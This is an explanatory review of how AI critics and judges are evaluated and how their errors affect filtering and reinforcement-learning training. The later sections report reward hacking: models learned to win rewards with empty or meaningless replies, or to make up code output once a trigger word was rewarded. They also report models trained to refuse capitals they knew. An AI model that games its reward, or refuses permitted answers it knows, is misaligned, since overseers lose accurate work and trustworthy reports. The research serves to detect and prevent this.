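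Suppose a covenant limits debt to three times annual earnings, and the borrower has $290 million of debt and $100 million of earnings. The borrower complies, and it could borrow another $10 million, or its earnings could fall by about 3.3%, before a breach. If a model answers that it could borrow $20 million, the system rejects the answer, however well the model explains it.

The small model first learned from 789 formulas written by a larger one. Hall and Eiers then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the limits stated in each covenant. For a limit of 3.0, the solver tested each formula at ratios of 2.94, 3.0 and 3.06. The formula had to allow the borrower to comply in the first two cases and report a breach in the third. A valid formula earned

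reward = 0.3 + 0.7 × share of tests passed

and an invalid one earned 0. This stage needed no correct formulas to compare with.

Hall and Eiers used the formulas to check seven models' answers to 2,527 questions about 143 covenants. These are four of the seven:

| Answering model | Its answers that were correct | Accepted answers that were correct | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
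|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.0% | 99.9% | 95.6% | 5.7% |

Precision stayed near 99% even on answers from Mistral-7B, about three-quarters of which were wrong, because the false acceptance rate was only 0.3%. With a false acceptance rate of 10% and the same recall, precision would have been 75%. Rejections were less useful for the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made so few mistakes that, by these rates, only about a third of its rejected answers were wrong.

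With the external calculation, the model writes the formula without seeing the answer, and the program compares only the results. The answer's tone, length and reasoning can't influence the verdict, so a high score can't come from reacting to them. A wrong answer passes only if the formula gives the same wrong result. That is unlikely for a dollar amount, but more likely for a question with only three possible answers, such as whether the borrower complies. A change of answering model also matters less, because the formula stays the same whichever model wrote the answer.

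In effect, the system produces its own reference answers. Many critics may do something similar when they solve the question again, but this system does it more accurately. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.8% with formulas, whereas its untrained base model scored 64.8% when it answered directly from the covenant. Much of the remaining risk is that the formula misstates the covenant, which can cause errors for every set of figures.

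A high test score did not rule out such misreadings. Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the correct answer to every benchmark question about their covenants, but the solver found that 50 of them (12.6%) differed from the reference formula. Most of the 50 applied a covenant before the date it took effect, which no benchmark question covered. The solver found these errors, which an ordinary set of test questions would have missed, because it could search all possible figures and dates for a difference.

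No reference formula exists in real use, so Hall and Eiers propose comparing the formulas of two separately trained models. The models' formulas agreed on 92% of the covenants. On those, the system wrongly rejected at most 0.8% of correct answers and caught 94.4% to 99.7% of the wrong ones. An analyst would review the covenants on which the formulas disagreed.

The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. The reference formulas come from two language models, one of which also supplied training formulas, and no expert checked them. Keeping only the covenants on which the two models agreed also made the benchmark easier. The method works only where a rule can be written as a formula, so it offers little help with judging an essay or a research proposal.

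### Calibrated scores can still be biased

When no calculation is possible, a user may hope to rely on the critic's probability. That score can be read as the chance that an answer is correct only if the critic is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. But calibration doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. If 60% of all answers are correct, a critic that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

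A critic can also be well calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose a critic gives a score of 0.75 to each of 100 plainly written answers and 100 emotional ones, and 90 of the plain answers and 60 of the emotional ones are correct. Overall, 150 of the 200 are correct, which matches the score, but the score is too low for the plain answers and too high for the emotional ones.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text, as the specialised checker jev-1.13.0 did in the previous section. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Each model chose the better of two responses, before and after the researchers added a cue that should not matter, such as an invented citation or a claim that most people preferred one response. The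 researchers measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed when they added the cue, minus the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

They measured calibration by sorting the verdicts into ten groups by confidence. With n_b verdicts in group b out of N in total, the calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

The table compares this error, on a set of real user questions, with the average bias over all the tests. Lower is better in both columns.

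| Model | Calibration error | Average bias, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.07 | 11.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.07 | 11.2 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.08 | 10.9 |
| Tev1 4B | 0.09 | 11.7 |
| Kev 4B | 0.10 | 13.4 |
| Clef | 0.18 | 11.8 |
| Clef Flash | 0.21 | 10.6 |
| Solar Decide | 0.25 | 7.8 |

Better calibration did not go with less bias. Solar Decide had the worst calibration and the lowest average bias, though it also changed about one in ten verdicts on this set when given the same prompt twice.

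Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the researchers rewrote the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both responses in that test reached the right answer, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so the drop doesn't mean that the models mistook correct answers for wrong ones. The rewriting may have made the better response less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

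A comparison with the original model suggests that turning a language model into a decision model can add a bias. Telling Qwen3.8-27B that most people preferred the worse response changed 6% of its verdicts, beyond those that changed by chance. For two decision models built on it, the figures were 26% and 27%. The difference may come from fine-tuning, the lack of a written explanation, or the different form of the request.

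A model's confidence partly predicted which verdicts the cues would reverse. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. An emotional tone or an invented citation on the better response reversed even confident verdicts. In about a fifth of cases or more, some cues also moved the probability by more than 0.1 without changing which response won. That would not matter when only the winner is needed, but in a critic that judges single answers, a similar shift could push an answer across the acceptance threshold.

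### Testing a newly fine-tuned critic

A team could test a new critic in the following order, with the untrained base model as a comparison throughout.

1. Check the labels. Ask experts to judge a sample of answers without seeing the labels, including some on which the critic confidently disagrees with the label and some on which the two agree. Mistakes in the second group matter most, because they make the critic look better than it is.

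2. Keep some questions and at least one strong answering model out of training. This gives four test sets, from familiar questions answered by familiar models to new questions answered by a new one. Report the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each set.

3. Try to predict the labels without checking the answers. Train a small classifier on the words of the answer alone, and another on its length, format and source. If either comes close to the critic's score, the test set cannot show that the critic does any checking.

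4. Edit the answers. Change the features that the small classifiers used, but leave the answer as correct or as wrong as it was. The critic's verdict should stay the same. Then change a figure or step so that a correct answer becomes wrong, but keep its style, and see whether the critic now rejects it. Make the style edits to both correct and wrong answers, because a feature that the critic dislikes leads to false rejections only on correct ones.

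5. Score the critic separately on the answers that the small classifiers get wrong, and count the answers that only the classifiers get right.

6. Report results by answering model, subject and type of error, with natural errors separate from planted ones. Then calculate precision for the base rate expected in use.

7. Check calibration within each of these groups. Choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers and measure the error rates on another.

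8. Collect enough wrong answers to support the claim. If the critic accepts none of n wrong answers, its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong answers without a single false acceptance.

9. Repeat the tests on fresh answers whenever the answering model changes. If the critic will supply rewards for training, also search for wrong answers that it accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), six judges had balanced accuracies of 93% to 99% on 1,000 fixed answers, but the researchers still audited them for loopholes before training, because a model in training can learn to exploit weaknesses that a fixed test set does not contain.

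## Which errors matter when the verdict is used to filter answers or train a model?

Whether a critic's false acceptances or false rejections do more harm depends on how its verdicts are used. A system that filters answers can recover from a false rejection by generating another answer, but a false acceptance becomes its final answer. When the verdicts are used to train a model, both errors change that model. When a person reads the critic's objections, false rejections mainly waste that person's time.

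### Filtering repeated attempts

Suppose that a model tries a question up to N times, and the system submits the first answer that the critic accepts. Each try has a chance b of being correct. The critic accepts a correct answer with probability r and a wrong one with probability f. (Earlier sections wrote the false acceptance rate as a, but Iyengar uses that letter differently here.) Let a be the chance that a try is correct and the critic accepts it, and s the chance that the critic accepts a try at all:

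a = b × r

s = b × r + (1 − b) × f

The system submits a correct answer on try k if the critic rejects the first k − 1 tries, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and then accepts a correct one, which has probability a. Adding up the tries from 1 to N gives

chance of submitting a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that makes all N tries and then submits one of the accepted answers at random. The formula multiplies the critic's precision by the chance that it accepts at least one answer. Extra tries raise only that chance, so the probability of success approaches the precision but never exceeds it. The gap between the precision and b is the verifier gain.

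Take a model that is right 20% of the time. A lenient critic has a recall of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.2, and a strict one has 0.6 and 0.05. Their precisions are 0.53 and 0.75. The table shows the chance of each outcome:

| Tries | Lenient: correct | Lenient: wrong | Lenient: nothing accepted | Strict: correct | Strict: wrong | Strict: nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
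| 5 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Whether a lenient or a strict critic is better depends on how many tries the developer can run. The lenient critic is better for up to five tries, because the strict one often rejects every answer. From six tries on, the strict critic is ahead, and its lead grows to 22 percentage points.

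Which critic is better also depends on what counts as failure. At five tries the lenient critic submits a correct answer slightly more often than the strict one, but it submits a wrong answer nearly three times as often. The strict critic is therefore already better for anyone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one. If the system must always answer, it can submit one of the rejected answers when the critic accepts none. The strict critic rejects more correct answers, so it gains more from this fallback and moves ahead at five tries, 0.48 to 0.47.

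The formula assumes that every try at a question is independent and has the same chance of being right. That chance varies greatly between questions, so a developer has to apply the formula to each question and average the results. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets MATH benchmark problems right on 27% of tries on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. On those problems, extra tries mostly give the critic more chances to accept a wrong answer.

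### Choosing an operating point from a labelled sample

Iyengar's SPLIT method, from October 2026, makes this choice using a labelled sample. The developer usually collects 8 to 64 answers to each sample question, along with their correctness labels and the critic's verdicts or scores. SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies between questions, how often the critic makes each error, and how far repeated verdicts or different answering models share mistakes. It then predicts the success of each combination of answering models, number of tries, number of verdicts per answer and threshold, and picks the best one within the budget.

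Iyengar fitted SPLIT on half of the questions in each test and used the other half to compare its choice with the best choice in hindsight. In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of that best choice. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

One test used a critic that scores an agent's attempts to fix software bugs. When the agent had only one attempt, accepting only scores above 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected some correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. SPLIT used no threshold for one attempt, a low one for two attempts, and a higher one for four or more. On average, it scored 0.33 points below the best choice, compared with 2.62 points below for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for ignoring the critic. A version of SPLIT that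 assumed the same error rates for every bug scored 2.36 points below the best choice, because this critic was more lenient on easy bugs.

However, submitting the attempt this critic scored highest beat every threshold when there were two or more attempts. With 16 attempts, the margin was 4.4 points. That method can also do worse than a single verdict, as the GPQA results in an earlier section show, so it too needs testing on labelled answers.

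The best number of verdicts per answer also varied. When a verdict used as much compute as another try, getting one verdict per answer lost 2.6 points on GPQA and getting nine lost 3.8, while SPLIT lost 0.02. On MATH-500, one verdict per answer lost only 0.1 points.

SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error was common to all the options and SPLIT lost only 0.54 points. It needs many labels. That test used 32 answers to each of 64 problems, or about 2,000 labels per answering model, which are easy to produce with an answer key but expensive if experts have to judge each answer. The sampled answers must also come from the models that will be used.

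### Random errors in a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a group of answers to each question, and the critic gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that the critic's errors are random, so every correct answer has the same chance r of a reward and every wrong answer the same chance f. The group average cancels out when we compare the two, and the expected advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is

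r − f

This is Youden's J from the first section. It equals 1 for a perfect critic, 0.7 for the lenient critic above and 0.55 for the strict one. As long as r exceeds f, random errors shrink the advantage of correct answers but don't reverse it, so the model still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. If r equals f, the model learns nothing about correctness, and if f is larger, it learns to give wrong answers.

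Many training methods also divide the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the advantage then becomes

(r − f) / √(s × (1 − s))

where s is again the share of answers that the critic accepts. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the two critics give almost the same signal, 1.48 for the lenient one and 1.50 for the strict one. Once the model is right half of the time, the lenient critic's signal is stronger, at 1.41 to 1.17. So a critic that is better for filtering ten tries can be worse for training, even when its errors are random.

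Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with randomly corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when r − f was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that, with unlimited training, any positive value leads to the same accuracy as perfect rewards.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, for example, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, but with r − f at 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

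Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on MATH-500 when trained with clean rewards and 72.0% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence for tolerance may not extend to other families. Even random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, but Llama and OLMo models did not show the same gain.

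### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

The formula r − f describes a whole training run only if the error rates stay the same. If the critic reliably rewards wrong answers that have a particular feature, training makes that feature more common, and the false acceptance rate rises until the critic rewards nearly everything. Right and wrong answers then get the same reward, so the model can learn nothing more from the critic.

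Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a program that had the right answers, and added errors of chosen kinds to the program's verdicts. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to use a different format. Even when the program rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model eventually learned to answer correctly in Chinese.

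Predictable false acceptances did more damage. When the program accepted answers that were only roughly right, the false acceptance rate approached 100% within about 50 training steps and accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the program accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Accuracy was 85.6% with clean rewards, but it levelled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was one that often opens a polite reply, and fell to 0.6% when the word was associated with programming.

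The two words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. It could add a polite opening and still do the sum correctly. When it used the programming word, it wrote code and made up the output instead of calculating it. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under perfect rewards. For triggers that were common before training, a negative value usually led to collapse and a positive value to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, because the model seldom produced them and the genuine rewards discouraged them.

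The program's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. When it accepted rough answers that were off in only one direction, either too high or too low, it made fewer false acceptances at the start than when it accepted both. But the final results were worse, especially for an OLMo model, probably because the rewards pushed the model's answers in that direction.

Using perfect rewards on every tenth step made the plateaus temporary, but preventing a collapse took perfect rewards on every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. These experiments used small models, one arithmetic task and artificial errors, so they show how the damage happens but not how often it would happen with real critics.

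### When better test scores make a worse reward

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure without planting any errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, at first using a program to compare its results with the answer key. The program often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4, so they had a language model recheck the rejected answers. This checker was reference-based, meaning it could see the key, but a critic without the key is unlikely to be safer.

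A small reasoning model was fine-tuned on examples of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. The precision and recall in this table cover only answers that the program had rejected. The next column shows how often each checker accepted empty, meaningless or manipulative replies, averaged over 13 kinds of such replies.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Such replies accepted | Result as a training reward |
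|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, not fine-tuned | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | No exploitation seen |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | Exploited after about 450 steps |
| xVerify, fine-tuned, verdict only | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | No exploitation seen |

Fine-tuning the checker had improved both standard measures, although a better prompt may explain part of the gain. But after about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned checker, the model began earning rewards for meaningless replies, and its reward jumped while its real accuracy fell. Even its best version from before that point averaged only 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when the checker had not been fine-tuned and 55.0% with the program alone.

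The untuned checker also accepted many such replies in the direct test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find them. A training run in which the model doesn't exploit the checker is therefore evidence only about models of similar strength.

With xVerify as the checker, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend checkers that give a verdict directly, because they write no reasoning that a misleading reply could steer. The comparison only weakly supports that explanation, since xVerify also had twice as many parameters and different training data.

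Other cases in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that leaving out the reasoning is not enough. When Li and colleagues used a judge's yes-or-no verdicts for training on mathematics, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Retraining the judge on known exploits prevented the collapses, but a new search still found replies that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues rewarded a model with a critic's scores for its individual reasoning steps, and the model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

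The survey also records conflicting advice about training critics, with some researchers prioritizing precision and others r − f. Prioritizing r − f makes sense when errors are random, but neither metric measures whether the model can learn to trigger the critic's mistakes. Comparing rewards with trusted labels during training is a more useful way to detect this problem.

### What a trained model takes from its judge

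Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that false rejections can do lasting damage when the model can avoid them by not answering. These errors may seem safer in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where the models learned to avoid them. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

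Most of the judges had no answer key. They gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold for acceptance. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B trained with a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B. "True reward" is the trained model's score on new questions, graded against the real answers. A model would score 100 if it answered every question correctly and 50 if it always declined. The last column covers 187 capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the model could name before training and that were not in the training data.

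| Threshold | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | r − f | True reward | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 0.38 | 81.7 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 0.56 | 81–82 | 42% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 0.52 | 74.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 0.42 | 69.0 | 98% |

The untrained model scored 80.7, and training with the answer key raised this to 83.7. The second threshold had the highest r − f, accepted as many answers as the answer key and gave a good overall score, but the trained model stopped giving 42% of the capitals it knew. With equally strict random rejections, it stopped giving only 4% to 5%. Average error rates cannot reveal this loss because it depended on which answers the errors affected.

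The strictest judge had rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states in training. To confirm that these verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed them only for those 12 of the 750 training questions. When none of the 12 answers were rejected, Llama refused 31% of the known capitals in the test. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were.

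Four rejections were probably enough because they made the average reward for answering slightly lower than the reward for declining. The training set had 17 questions about former states, and the model got five of them wrong. With four of its correct answers also rejected, only 8 of the 17 were rewarded, an average of 0.47. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered about 95% of the questions it had declined correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

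Verdicts on single answers had much less effect on new questions. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question but rarely showed the same preference on others. Correct verdicts also helped little. Even models trained with the answer key chose which new questions to answer no better than the untrained model did when it wrote 32 answers and declined if they disagreed. Training with the key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions.

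Patterns in the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When the judge rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to these questions in all eight runs. This fits Egashira and colleagues' results, because a word or format can appear in the answer to any question.

With a strict majority vote of five judges, Llama still lost 95% of the known capitals, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Rewarding the model for matching the majority of its own earlier answers, or for declining when fewer than 20 of 32 agreed, worked better. This method scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, averaged over two models and three datasets, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the capitals. It did worse when a model was confidently wrong, so the cut-off still needs checking against labels.

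The experiments cover only short factual questions with an option to decline, and the researchers wrote the list of capitals themselves, but they found the same pattern for questions about which country something is in. A practical precaution is to group a critic's rejections by question type before training and look for types where it rejects most of the answers the untrained model gives consistently.

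### When a person reads the flags

If the critic only flags answers for a person to check, the person can overrule a false rejection before it does any harm. The main cost is attention. Suppose that the two critics from the start of this section review 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct:

| Critic | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
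| Lenient | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Strict | 95 | 360 | 21% |

The strict critic finds 15 more errors but raises 285 more flags, or 19 checks for each extra error. At ten minutes per check, that is more than three hours per error. That time may be justified for a medical calculation but not for a minor mistake in a summary. With ten tries and an automatic filter, the strict critic was clearly better, because rejecting a correct answer required only another try.

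False alarms make up a larger share of flags when errors are rare. For example, in a list of 1,000 references with ten faulty ones, the best combination of program and model in *HALLMARK* would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 37 genuine references. Roughly four in five flags would then be false alarms. A reader who gets used to dismissing false alarms may start to dismiss real errors too.

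A person who reads only the flagged answers will also never see a false acceptance. Huang and colleagues' checker accepted replies that any reader would have seen were meaningless. Reviewers should therefore spend part of their time on a random sample of accepted answers, even though most will be correct.
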